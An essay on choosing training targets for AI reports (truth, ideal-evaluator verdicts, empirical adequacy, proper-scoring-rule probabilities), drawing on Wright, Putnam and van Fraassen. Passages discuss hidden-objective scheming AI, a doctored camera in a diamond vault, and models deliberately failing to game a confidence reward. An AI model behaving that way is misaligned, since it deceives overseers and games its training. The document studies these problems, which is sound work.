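In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can ask the same about an ideal evaluator, even one whose verdicts always match the truth. A realist can agree that an omniscient being would believe all the truths, and hold that it believes them because they are true. As Wright describes realism in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, which opinions are true does not depend on what anyone actually believes.

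One way to test whether a verdict tracks a fact is to imagine changing only the judges. A program that crashes on an empty list would still crash if every expert came to approve of it, so their earlier verdict was tracking a fact. If everyone stopped finding a joke funny, it is much less clear that the joke would still be funny.

Whether verdicts track facts or make answers true matters when an evaluator who meets the specification gives a strange verdict. If verdicts track facts, the developers should suspect the specification and look for what the evaluator missed, but if verdicts make answers true, the evaluator can't have missed anything. Whether an AI system is pursuing a hidden objective is clearly a fact that doesn't depend on the evaluator's verdict. A committee could satisfy every item on a list of improvements, approve the system and still be mistaken.

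### The biases of real judges

Attempts to build an improved evaluator start with real people, and the intended improvements do not always help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people to answer questions that were difficult for non-specialists. The participants could talk to a language model that was right on 75 per cent of the questions, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, though it did improve accuracy where the model was wrong. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online, which gave them more of the time and evidence that are supposed to make an evaluator ideal. They became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were incorrect.

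AI evaluators have biases too. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI models rated the strength of short policy arguments from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Sol rated the same national security argument 0.36 when the prompt attributed it to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when the prompt attributed it to College Republicans. The two names made almost no difference to its rating of a civil rights argument (0.74 and 0.72).

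Loi argues that hiding the names is not neutral, even though it seems like an obvious improvement. When nobody can check a claim directly, it can be relevant who is making it and whether they give anything up by doing so. Someone has to decide when the source should count and include that decision in the description of the ideal evaluator. Until then, a model that learns from these judges' labels may become an evaluation simulator and reproduce their habits.

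### Where an ideal verdict may be all there is

The target works best where it makes no sense to suppose that the best-placed judges could all miss the truth. Wright thinks this holds of comedy and, on many views, of morality. For such subjects he can show that superassertibility behaves as truth should. His argument assumes that every truth in the subject is knowable, that whatever is knowable is superassertible, and that a statement and its negation cannot both be superassertible. If P is true, the first two assumptions make it superassertible. If P were superassertible but false, not-P would be true and therefore also superassertible, which the third assumption rules out. Misak (2026) classes Wright as an alethic pluralist, someone who holds that different properties make statements true in different subjects. A person can therefore accept this account for comedy and still be a realist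 about historical facts, such as those about Caesar.

Colour may be another case. Hookway quotes Peirce's 1904 claim that calling a rose red means only that it will look red to a normal eye in daylight. This specifies E and I in a few words, and developers could hire people with normal eyesight to judge colours in daylight.

Taste is harder because disputes of inclination, such as the one about snails, may continue even among ideal judges. If they do, Wright's assumption about negations looks doubtful. Developers can specify whose taste counts, but that changes the question. In ethics, the target suits people who think an act is right if fully informed and impartial judges would approve of it. A moral realist will reply that such judges approve of the act because it is right, and that they might even be wrong about it.

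Some matters, such as whether a greeting is polite in a certain town, depend on what people actually accept. It would be a mistake to imagine wiser townspeople and use their judgment, because they might have different manners. The evaluator needs only better information about the existing custom.

### The defenders' best case

Putnam's strongest argument concerned theories that pass every test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that realists must either allow that such a theory could still be false or accept that even a word like "cat" is massively indeterminate, and he found both absurd. If no observation, calculation or criticism could ever count against a theory, it is hard to say what it would mean for the theory to be false.

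Wright's repaired principle preserves this thought while ruling out much less than the older definitions did. It allows that Borden may have been guilty even though nobody can now find out, and that some truths exist only because nobody investigates them. It rules out only that people in the best describable position to judge something could be wrong about it. A realist can accept this for almost every example so far.

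It is hard to accept in general, however. Putnam's later example was the conjecture that there are no intelligent extraterrestrials. Wright suggests that good enough conditions for judging it would include a thorough understanding of how intelligent life arises and how matter is distributed through the universe. But such life might have arisen just once elsewhere, by an extremely unlikely accident, on a planet too distant for any signal to reach us. People with the best possible theory would then reasonably but wrongly conclude that we are alone.

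The practical argument for training toward an ideal evaluator's verdict is more persuasive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*, Peirce thought that calling a belief true implies that it will withstand future inquiry. Developers can partly test whether a model's answers would do so by having a slower, better-equipped panel review a sample and counting how many it upholds.

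In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that truth for language models is a communal consensus. They consider models that process only text and so have contact with the world only through training data, human ratings and conversation, all of which people can alter. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to assert that apples are rainbow-colored. They conclude that nothing guarantees that a model's words represent the world, and that feedback from the people it deals with makes its statements correct or incorrect.

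This is a reasonable account of where a model's standards come from, but it does not show that meeting those standards makes a statement true. A child whose parents taught it that apples are rainbow-coloured would have a false belief. Arai and Tsugawa say that people can easily "distort" the truths that reach a model, which makes sense only if there is a truth to distort. Their argument also supports actual rather than ideal consensus. They note that AI models can now give one another feedback without humans, and on their view the models' approval would then determine what counts as correct, which is unlikely to reassure a developer who worries about approval as a target.

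### Truth, ideal verdict and actual verdict on three questions

The first and third rows of this comparison are invented.

| Question | Truth | Ideal verdict | Actual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this function crash on an empty list? | Yes | Yes, after the engineer tries one | No, because the engineer did not think of trying one |
| Did Lizzie Borden kill her parents with an axe? | Whatever happened in the house settles it | Perhaps none from the surviving evidence; a witness would have known | A jury acquitted her in 1893 |
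| Is this comedy sketch funny? | Plausibly nothing beyond the ideal verdict | Yes, from rested viewers who understand the references | No, from someone rating their three-hundredth sketch of the day |

For the function, the true answer is also the one an ideal evaluator would give, so a developer loses nothing by aiming at the ideal evaluator's verdict. The engineer also learns that the next step is to run the function on an empty list.

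In the Lizzie Borden case, the actual evaluator's verdict, the ideal evaluator's verdict and the truth can all differ. An evaluator who relies on the court record might reward "no" as the answer to whether she committed the murders, although her acquittal means only that the prosecution did not prove its case. An ideal evaluator with only the surviving evidence might reward "nobody can tell". If she did commit them, both answers leave out the fact that the question was about. "Nobody can tell" is still a much better answer for a model that has no more evidence than we do, but a model that had somehow found better evidence should not give it.

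The developer should aim at the ideal verdict on the sketch and pay for shorter working days for the raters so that they are rested. If Wright's view of comedy is correct, rested and well-informed viewers can't be wrong about whether the sketch is funny.

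## Reporting what is there or only what could be observed

Developers could keep truth as the target but require a model to be right only about some subjects, rather than replace truth with an ideal evaluator's verdict on every question. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a limit of this kind for science in *The Scientific Image* (1980). His view, constructive empiricism, is that "Science aims to give us theories which are empirically adequate", or roughly, right about everything people could observe.

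The rival view is scientific realism, which holds that science aims at a literally true account of the whole world, including things nobody could see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, the two views also differ on what accepting a theory involves. Realists think it involves believing that the theory is true, while constructive empiricists think it involves believing only that the theory is empirically adequate, along with a commitment to work with it, for example by trying to fit new findings into it. On the constructive empiricist view, a chemist can therefore accept the molecular theory of gases and use it every day without having an opinion about whether molecules exist.

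Van Fraassen does not share Dummett's doubts about truth beyond verification. He takes "There are electrons" literally, as a statement that is true or false, but thinks a theory can be wrong about electrons and still achieve the aim of science. Scientists who believe in electrons are not irrational, but they believe more than science requires. The aim of science here is the standard of success for the whole activity, which may differ from what individual scientists want, such as fame. A training target is a standard in the same sense, and the model need not have it as a goal.

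### What "observable" and "empirically adequate" mean

For van Fraassen, something is observable if there are circumstances in which human beings would observe it with their unaided senses if it were present to them. He offers this as a rough guide and accepts that there are borderline cases. The moons of Jupiter are observable because someone close enough would see them, but electrons are not, because nobody could see one from any distance.

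In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen (2001) shows that light itself is unobservable, using a device built by the physicist Arthur Zajonc. A lamp shines into a box without lighting the walls or anything inside. Anyone who looks in sees only blackness until a lever moves an object into the beam, where it appears brightly lit. We see illuminated things, and "light" belongs to our theory of why we see them.

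In the simple version of van Fraassen's definition, a theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. This covers past, present and future events, including those that nobody ever observes. It therefore covers whether Socrates sneezed, since anyone in the cell could have heard him. Van Fraassen concedes that the results of measurement "will never all be in". So constructive empiricism already includes truths that nobody can check, as long as they concern observable things.

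The simple version has a difficulty, because if a table is a collection of molecules, believing in the table seems to commit us to molecules. Van Fraassen's stricter definition treats a theory as a family of models, which are mathematical structures that satisfy its laws. Parts of each model, called its empirical substructures, are meant to represent observable phenomena. The theory is empirically adequate if it has at least one model whose empirical substructures match the structure of all the actual observable phenomena. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* describes a model containing billiard balls and molecules. If we remove the molecules, the remaining balls, with their observable properties and relations, must correspond to the real balls for the theory to be adequate. A person can believe in this correspondence without believing in the molecules,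 though Michael Friedman has questioned whether the definition really separates the two beliefs.

### Arguments about stopping at the observable

People often defend agnosticism about unobservables by pointing to rival theories that predict exactly the same observations. Henri Poincaré's example was a surveyor who measures the angles of a triangle between three mountaintops and finds that they add up to 180 degrees. Space may be Euclidean and light may travel in straight lines, or space may be curved and a force may bend the light by just enough to produce the same result. If every theory has such a rival, and the evidence supports both equally, we never have reason to believe one over the other.

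Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied that theories yield predictions only when combined with other assumptions, such as those about instruments. These assumptions change as science advances, so theories that make the same predictions today may make different ones later. Evidence can also support a theory indirectly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the random jittering of particles in a liquid supported atomic theory, although it was not a consequence of that theory. Critics add that the usual examples of rival theories with identical predictions are artificial.

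Constructive empiricists would do better without this argument, because it also counts against the beliefs they allow. Gideon Rosen compared the hypothesis that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it fits everything observable, with the hypothesis that it fits everything observed *so far*. Our present evidence cannot favour either, so by the same reasoning we should not believe even that a theory is empirically adequate. Van Fraassen argues more modestly that believing in empirical adequacy is already a risk, but a smaller one than believing the whole theory, and that taking the smaller risk does not oblige anyone to take the larger.

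Realists answer that we already infer hidden causes in daily life. Someone who finds nibbled cheese and hears scratching in the wall concludes that there are mice, because mice best explain the evidence. By the same rule, we should conclude that molecules exist, because they best explain how gases behave. Van Fraassen replies that people who reason this way may be concluding only that the best explanation is empirically adequate, meaning that it is right about everything observable. Mice are observable, so in their case the two conclusions amount to the same thing. The conclusions differ only for unobservable things like molecules, so the mouse example can't show which rule we follow. He adds that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot, and that false theories can explain well, as Newton's theory of gravitation explains the tides.

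Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Van Fraassen compared theories to animals in competition. Scientists discard those that make false predictions, so it is no surprise that the survivors make true ones. This explains why current theories fit the tests they have already passed. It is a less convincing explanation of why some theories go on to predict things nobody had in mind when devising them. Van Fraassen can answer that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that realists also end with basic laws they cannot explain. That is fair, but realists at least offer a reason for the new successes.

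The history of science seems to favour the other side. Laudan listed successful theories whose central terms, according to current science, referred to nothing. These terms include the ether, caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) and phlogiston (a substance that burning was thought to release). Realists respond that the best old theories were approximately right. Newton's mechanics follows from special relativity as speeds become small compared with that of light, but no such relation connects phlogiston to oxygen. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom van Fraassen quotes, divides mature theories into a "hard" part that lasts and a "soft" part that changes. The hard part is mostly equations, and the soft part is the picture of reality that explains why the equations work.

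Van Fraassen cannot conclude from this record that today's theories are probably false too, because he rejects induction, inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones. In *Constructive Empiricism*, Norton (2023) thinks this defeats constructive empiricism as a whole, because if past success is no evidence of future success, we have no more reason to trust a theory's predictions about tomorrow's observations than its claims about electrons.

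Bradley Monton and van Fraassen partly answer Norton's objection. They argue that if science aimed only to fit what people had already observed, nobody would have a scientific reason to do an experiment that might produce something new. This is a good reason for science to *aim* at everything observable. It does not show that anyone is justified in believing a theory has achieved this aim, so that part of Norton's objection remains unanswered.

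### Microscopes, birds and very small grids

Grover Maxwell doubted that there was any principled line between seeing and inferring. We look through windowpanes, spectacles, binoculars, and weak and strong microscopes, and there is no obvious point in that series where observation ends. Paul Churchland added that it is an accident that humans can change their location but not their size. If we may believe in distant moons because we could travel to them, it seems arbitrary to withhold belief in viruses because we cannot shrink. Norton mentions migratory birds, which sense the Earth's magnetic field. Under constructive empiricism, we could believe in the field if we acquired that sense, although we may already map it better with compasses than the birds can.

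Van Fraassen replies that the line marks no difference in the world, only one that matters to what we believe. He also gives a reason for treating instruments differently. A person who sees a tree reflected in a lake can compare the reflection with the tree itself, but someone looking at a single-celled creature through a microscope has only the image and has to assume that it corresponds to something. He thinks of the instrument as producing a new observable phenomenon, as the weather produces a rainbow, which several people can see and photograph although there is no coloured arch in the sky.

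Ian Hacking's example challenges this view. A machine makes metal grids of the same shape in smaller and smaller sizes, until they are too small to see. Microscopes that work on different physical principles all show the expected shape. Van Fraassen answers that "we made the grid that way" assumes what is in dispute, and that agreement among instruments need not have a true explanation. His answer is consistent, but few people will believe it. We can compare the image with the object for the larger grids, as we can with the tree, and it would be strange if the microscope stopped being reliable at exactly the size where we can no longer see the grid.

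Van Fraassen's view can still hold if the line between the observable and the unobservable moves somewhat. He does not much mind if readers count what they see through an optical microscope as observed, as long as they agree that some such line matters for understanding science.

### Three instructions for a model

Van Fraassen was writing about science. But we can treat a model's report as a small theory of its surroundings and extend his distinction to it. Developers might then give the model any of three instructions:

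1. Predict the sensor readings.
2. Be right about everything observable, whether or not anyone observes it.
3. Be right about everything, including what nobody could observe.

In the diamond vault case, a robber takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing it in place. A model that predicts the picture perfectly has followed the first instruction, but if it reports that the diamond is still there, it has not followed the second. Nobody saw the theft, but it was observable, because anyone standing in the vault would have seen it. Constructive empiricism therefore requires more than matching the sensors or an evaluator who sees only the camera footage. A developer can reject both targets without being a realist about electrons.

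The second instruction leaves out some of what happened. If the robber fooled the camera through a physical effect in its transistors, the model must report that the diamond is gone, but it is allowed to have a false theory of the transistors. If the robber instead left a replica that can be told from the diamond only in a laboratory, the difference between the two stones might be unobservable, but someone could still have observed the robber carrying one out and putting the other down.

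Some work on AI uses the term "empirical adequacy" for a weaker standard than van Fraassen's. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) applies constructive empiricism to explaining an opaque trained model. In one example, the opaque model predicts whether abalone, a kind of shellfish, have reached a target age. The proposed "theory" is a simpler, readable model that must agree with the opaque one on every available observation, and its makers must revise it when a new observation conflicts with it. Suppose the simpler model matches the first 1,000 predictions but would get the next one wrong. By the paper's standard, it is adequate until someone makes the next observation. In van Fraassen's sense, it was never adequate if that observation was ever going to be available. An auditor can more easily check whether a model meets the paper's standard, but that standard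 demands even less than the first instruction, because future readings don't count until they arrive.

### Two explanations of one disease

The second and third instructions can require different reports about the cause of a disease. Suppose an illness that weakens the muscles spreads through a valley. A model's theory is that a virus damages patients' nerves. A rival theory is that the virus is harmless and patients' own antibodies damage them. Both theories predict the same symptoms, number of cases and recovery times, and both fit all the hospital records.

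Now a doctor filters the antibodies out of some patients' blood. These patients will get stronger if antibodies are the cause, but not if the virus is. Both theories fit the records, but they predict different results here. The doctor can observe whether a patient can climb the stairs, so the second instruction requires the model to get this right. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends designing interventions that separate competing mechanisms in cases like this.

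Laboratory tests also help to separate the two theories. Suppose a test strip turns blue if antibodies have attacked the nerves and stays white otherwise. Although nobody can see the antibodies, anyone can see the strip, so if someone runs the test, both theories have to fit its colour. The second instruction therefore rules out many false mechanisms in a field where people experiment a great deal.

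But suppose the illness dies out before anyone tries the filter or the test, and no samples survive. Empirical adequacy covers only what actually happens, so both theories may be right about every observable event there will ever be. If antibodies did the damage, a model that reports "the virus damaged the nerves" has followed the second instruction but not the third, because its report is false.

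It is unclear how much this matters to patients. If a similar virus appears ten years later, doctors will want to know whether to filter the blood. If they assume that the new illness works like the old one, the two theories predict different results for living people, so the question is again about something observable. Mechanisms usually matter to patients because of consequences like these. But nobody in the first outbreak can list all the later situations in which knowing the right mechanism would help.

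*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether AI systems can propose mechanisms from data. The test combines mechanisms taken from papers in 14 scientific fields with datasets containing 17.98 million records. Xie and colleagues judge a proposed mechanism by its implications under conditions they withheld from the AI. Two mechanisms that imply the same things under all those conditions should therefore do equally well, so the test is closer to the second instruction than to the third. Even so, they found a substantial gap between the proposed mechanisms and the real ones.

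### Whose senses count

Churchland imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope attached to the left eye, who would say that they see viruses. Van Fraassen replied that viruses are observable if we count the humanoids as members of our epistemic community, the group whose observations our science has to fit. Otherwise, he said, the humanoids are reliable indicators, like a person with a microscope.

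The same choice arises for an AI with an ultraviolet camera or a laser range-finder. The second instruction, to report only what could be observed, covers whatever the AI can sense if it is one of us, but only its printed readings, and not what produced them, if it is an instrument. In a passage that Norton quotes, van Fraassen allows that the community might grow through a moral decision to count other animals "as persons". It would be odd if what an AI had to get right about ultraviolet radiation depended on whether we regarded it as a person.

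Developers could more simply list the instruments whose measurements count. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* comes close to this by treating direct measurements as observations, which makes its category of observable facts wider than van Fraassen's. Like his, this category includes facts that somebody could have observed but nobody does, such as an event at a particular moment. The paper classes agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable.

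Human senses are a poor boundary for safety because some dangers, such as carbon monoxide, have no colour or smell. Under the second instruction, a model monitoring a building must correctly predict whether the people inside will collapse, but it is allowed to be wrong about the gas. If an alarm empties the building, the most useful report is that people *would* have collapsed if they had stayed, even though nobody did. Van Fraassen thinks the truth of such statements depends on what the speaker holds fixed. "If Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion" may be true if we hold fixed that the fuse leads to gunpowder, but false if we also hold fixed that Tom is careful and would have disconnected the barrel first. A developer who adopts the second instruction should therefore add questions about what people would observe under stated conditions, and specify what to hold fixed.

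### A model that accepts its theories without believing them

A model that followed van Fraassen would use theories about unobservable things without asserting that the theories were true. It could work with whichever theory predicted best, and it would have less to retract when scientists changed their account of the unobservable things behind the equations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this attitude towards sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Researchers can use the features to predict and control the model without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. This is sensible when several accounts of the model's internal workings fit the same behaviour.

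One problem is that such a model could mislead people about what it believes. Van Fraassen allows people who accept a theory to answer questions in its terms, as though they believed it. Colleagues may understand the convention, but a patient who hears "a virus damages your nerves" will take it as a statement of belief. If an honest answer must match what the answerer believes, a model that merely accepts the virus theory is not being honest when it says this without qualification. It could instead say that the virus theory fits all the results so far and that an antibody theory does too. This small change in wording gives the patient a reason to ask about the blood filter.

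Agnosticism about other minds would have worse consequences. If intentions are unobservable, a model that follows only the second instruction need not be right about whether another AI system is scheming. It would have to be right about every observable act of sabotage, including those nobody notices, which is much more than today's evaluators can confirm. But if reviewers keep the system switched off and it never acts, no observable event distinguishes a schemer from a harmless system. A report that the system was harmless could then follow the second instruction and still be false. Reviewers deciding whether to switch the system on need to know what it would do, so they need either the third instruction or a version of the second that also covers what the system would do if switched on.

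## Rewarding true answers or well-supported probabilities

Reviewers who can't find out whether an AI system would scheme if they switched it on can still ask how likely it is to scheme. Developers could train a model to answer every uncheckable question with a probability, and the model would succeed if the evidence supported that probability. To do this, developers need a way to reward stated probabilities.

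### Three ways to score an answer

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a function crashes on an empty list. Let Y be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Let p be the model's credence in "yes" and r the probability it reports.

- **Right-or-wrong reward** is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- **The Brier score** is the penalty (r − Y)², so lower is better.
- **The logarithmic score** is ln r if Y = 1 and ln(1 − r) if Y = 0, so higher is better.

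Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its credence in "yes" is p. Its expected reward is p for answering "yes" and 1 − p for answering "no", so it should answer "yes" whenever p is above 0.5. Credences of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same answer, so the user can't tell a near-guess from near-certainty.

Letting the model divide its probability between the options doesn't help if the reward is the share it put on the correct one. *SanSi* (2026) points out that this reward is highest on average when all the probability is on one option. With a credence of 0.7, a model gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting 0.7, but 0.7 by reporting 1.

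The Brier score removes this incentive to exaggerate. The penalty is (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p, so:

expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The reported probability r affects the expected penalty only through (r − p)², where p is the model's credence. This term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the best report is the model's real credence. With a credence of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

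A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is another. Its expected value is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which rises with r until r reaches p, then falls. The two rules differ most at the extremes. Reporting 0 for something true gets a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

An accurate probability is useful only if the model tells the user what it is. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70 per cent confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, but states every answer without qualification. Its internal probabilities match its accuracy, but people who trust what it says will still be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

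### When the model also chooses the answer

Many questions ask for a name or a number, so the model has to give an answer and a probability that it is correct. If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and assigning it a probability of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that this happens in practice. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the Brier or logarithmic score alone, its accuracy on maths and reading questions fell almost to zero.

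Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding the right-or-wrong reward to the Brier score. Let C be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is not:

reward = C − (r − C)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports r = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its real confidence.

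Too heavy a Brier penalty can reward deliberate failure. If the penalty counts double, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model does better by failing on purpose when it is more likely wrong than right. Tan and colleagues tested this reward on questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the passages. Accuracy was lower than with a right-or-wrong reward, falling from 63 to 53 per cent on the easiest questions and from 21 to under 10 per cent on the hardest. The model gave up mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong anyway, which a developer watching only the average might easily miss.

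### The option to abstain

An exam can discourage guessing by giving partial credit for a blank answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns t. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, so the model should answer if p > t and abstain if p < t.

A penalty for errors has the same effect. If a wrong answer costs L and abstaining earns nothing, answering is worthwhile when

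p − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L/(1 + L).

A penalty of 3 therefore sets the threshold at 0.75. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. This sets the threshold at zero, so even a wild guess is better than abstaining. They asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule in the prompt. When abstaining earned 75 or 90 per cent of full credit, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

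When a model abstains, we learn only that its credence is below the threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, show how to obtain the credence itself. They first told the model a random threshold for each question, but its refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold. They then had it state a confidence r, and treated this as a decision to answer at every threshold up to r and abstain at every higher one. At a threshold of t, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and abstaining earns 2t − 1. Averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this gives 2r − r² for a correct answer and −r² for a wrong one, which is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

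### No outcome, no score

Every formula so far contains Y or C, so somebody has to supply the correct answer. Without that answer, developers can reward only "I don't know." If they reward it on uncheckable questions, the model will learn to abstain on all of them, including those about which it has strong evidence.

A delay in learning the outcome is much less of a problem. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes using the logarithmic score to train a model on predictions about events whose outcomes became known later. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model had better scores than one with 235 billion. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions made from news reports, and it matched much larger proprietary models on events from May to August 2025. Nobody could check these answers when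 the models gave them, but events soon settled the questions, which will not happen for Socrates' sneeze.

An evaluator's verdict is the obvious substitute. Let E be 1 if the evaluator says yes and 0 if the evaluator says no. A proper score computed from E calls for the model's credence that the *evaluator* will say yes. Suppose that the model's credence in the fact is 0.7, and that the evaluator says yes 90 per cent of the time when the fact holds and 60 per cent of the time when it does not. Then:

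probability that the evaluator says yes = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81

The model therefore scores best by reporting 0.81, although it believes 0.7. Training on this score produces an evaluation simulator that states probabilities. Tan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their limitations, where they say that noise in judging correctness may carry over into the model's confidence.

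Right-or-wrong reward does even worse with this evaluator, who is more likely than not to say "yes" whatever the facts. The model earns the most reward by always answering "yes", even when it is certain the truth is "no". If it reports a probability instead, that probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9 as its credence in the fact rises from 0 to 1. The report is biased but still carries information about the fact, so developers may be able to correct it.

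### Getting back from 0.81 to 0.7

Let a be the evaluator's rate of saying yes when the fact holds, and b the rate when it does not. The best report is r = ap + b(1 − p), which we can solve for p:

p = (r − b)/(a − b) = (0.81 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.6) = 0.7

Developers could also put the correction into the reward by replacing Y in the Brier score with (E − b)/(a − b), which equals 4/3 when the evaluator says yes and −2 when the evaluator says no. Both values fall outside the usual range of 0 to 1, but they average 1 when the fact holds and 0 when it doesn't, so the best report is still 0.7. This idea has some experimental support. Imperfect labels can replace true ones when developers have a good model of how the imperfect labels arise, according to *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026).

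Unfortunately, the correction depends heavily on the two rates. This table shows what developers would conclude from a report of 0.81 under different assumptions.

| Assumed rate of "yes" when the fact holds | Assumed rate of "yes" when it does not | Recovered credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.775 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The verdicts alone can't show which row is right, because each row implies that the evaluator says yes 81 per cent of the time. To measure the rates, developers need questions whose answers somebody knows. A senior engineer can provide the answers for code, but by definition nobody can for uncheckable questions. Developers could use the rates measured on checkable questions, but evaluators may well make different mistakes when they have less evidence.

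Even good estimates leave some difficulties. The model makes its report using its own beliefs about the evaluator, so the correction goes wrong if the model thinks the evaluator is more lenient than the developers do. Dividing by 0.3 also turns an error of 0.03 in the report into an error of 0.1 in the recovered credence. If the evaluator says yes equally often whether or not the fact holds, the formula divides by zero and there is nothing to recover. (Peer prediction, which scores reports against other reports, is an attempt to do without an answer key altogether.)

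### Three meanings of "evidence-appropriate"

Suppose that developers overcame all this. They would still have to decide whose evidence the probability should suit. In the diamond vault, the owner sees a video of the diamond in place, while the predictor's internal state contains strong signs that someone has doctored the camera. The reporter has learned to read some of these signs but not all. With invented numbers, the probability that the diamond is still there might be:

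| Meaning | Probability | What a developer would need in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own credence | 0.40 | A way of reading the reporter's beliefs |
| The probability on the evaluator's evidence | 0.95 | The video, and some idea of how often such videos mislead |
| The probability on all available evidence | 0.05 | The predictor's state, and the ability to interpret it |

Under a proper scoring rule, a model maximizes its expected score by reporting its own credence. That report is honest, but the model hasn't used the evidence well, because it has overlooked some of the signs of tampering.

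The probability supported by the evaluator's evidence is the easiest to check but the least useful, because the owner could have worked it out without the reporter. A reporter that met this standard perfectly would give a 0.95 probability that nothing was being stolen, even during a theft it had partly detected.

The owner wants the probability on all available evidence, but it isn't clear what counts as available. It might include the result of a cheap test that nobody has run, or a conclusion that would take a century of computing to reach. Damani and colleagues note that once a model has given an answer, the objective probability that it is correct is either 0 or 1, but that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain. If we define "available" broadly enough, this target becomes the truth itself wherever the evidence still exists.

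Some philosophers would judge the method that produces a report instead of the report itself. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions the reliabilist view, on which an AI system's outputs can be justified even if the system understands nothing, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. This view is attractive because developers can test reliability, but they can do so only on questions with known answers.

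### Is there one right credence?

Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one credence. Those who accept *uniqueness* think it does, while *permissivists* think reasonable people can sometimes have different credences given the same evidence.

Whether the number of dinosaurs was odd or even is a good case for uniqueness. Nothing we know favours either answer, so the right credence in each is 0.5, or extremely close to it. This credence is also much easier to check than the fact, since we can see that 0.9 is unreasonable even though we can't count the dinosaurs.

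Van Fraassen's well-known cube factory example is harder for uniqueness to handle. A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and we know nothing else about their sizes. How likely is it that the next cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less? If we treat all edge lengths as equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If we treat all face areas as equally likely, it is 1/4, because such a cube has a face of at most 1 square centimetre out of a possible 4. If we treat all volumes as equally likely, it is 1/8. A defender of uniqueness has to say that one of these answers, or some other number, is right, and it is hard to see how the evidence could favour any one of them.

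Estimates of the probability that an AI system is scheming seem more like the cubes than the dinosaurs. Given the same experiments, two careful models might report 0.02 and 0.10 because they started from different assumptions about how often training produces schemers. If permissivists are right, perhaps neither has made a mistake. Developers could still reject a report of 0.9 that ignored half the experiments, but they would have a range of acceptable answers rather than a single correct one.

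A good track record doesn't determine a single credence either. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 70 per cent of the statements it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. As *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes, a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate. Suppose that 70 of 100 statements are true. One model reports 0.7 for all of them. Another reports 0.9 for 50 statements, of which 45 are true, and 0.5 for the other 50, of which 25 are true. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but their probabilities differ for every statement.

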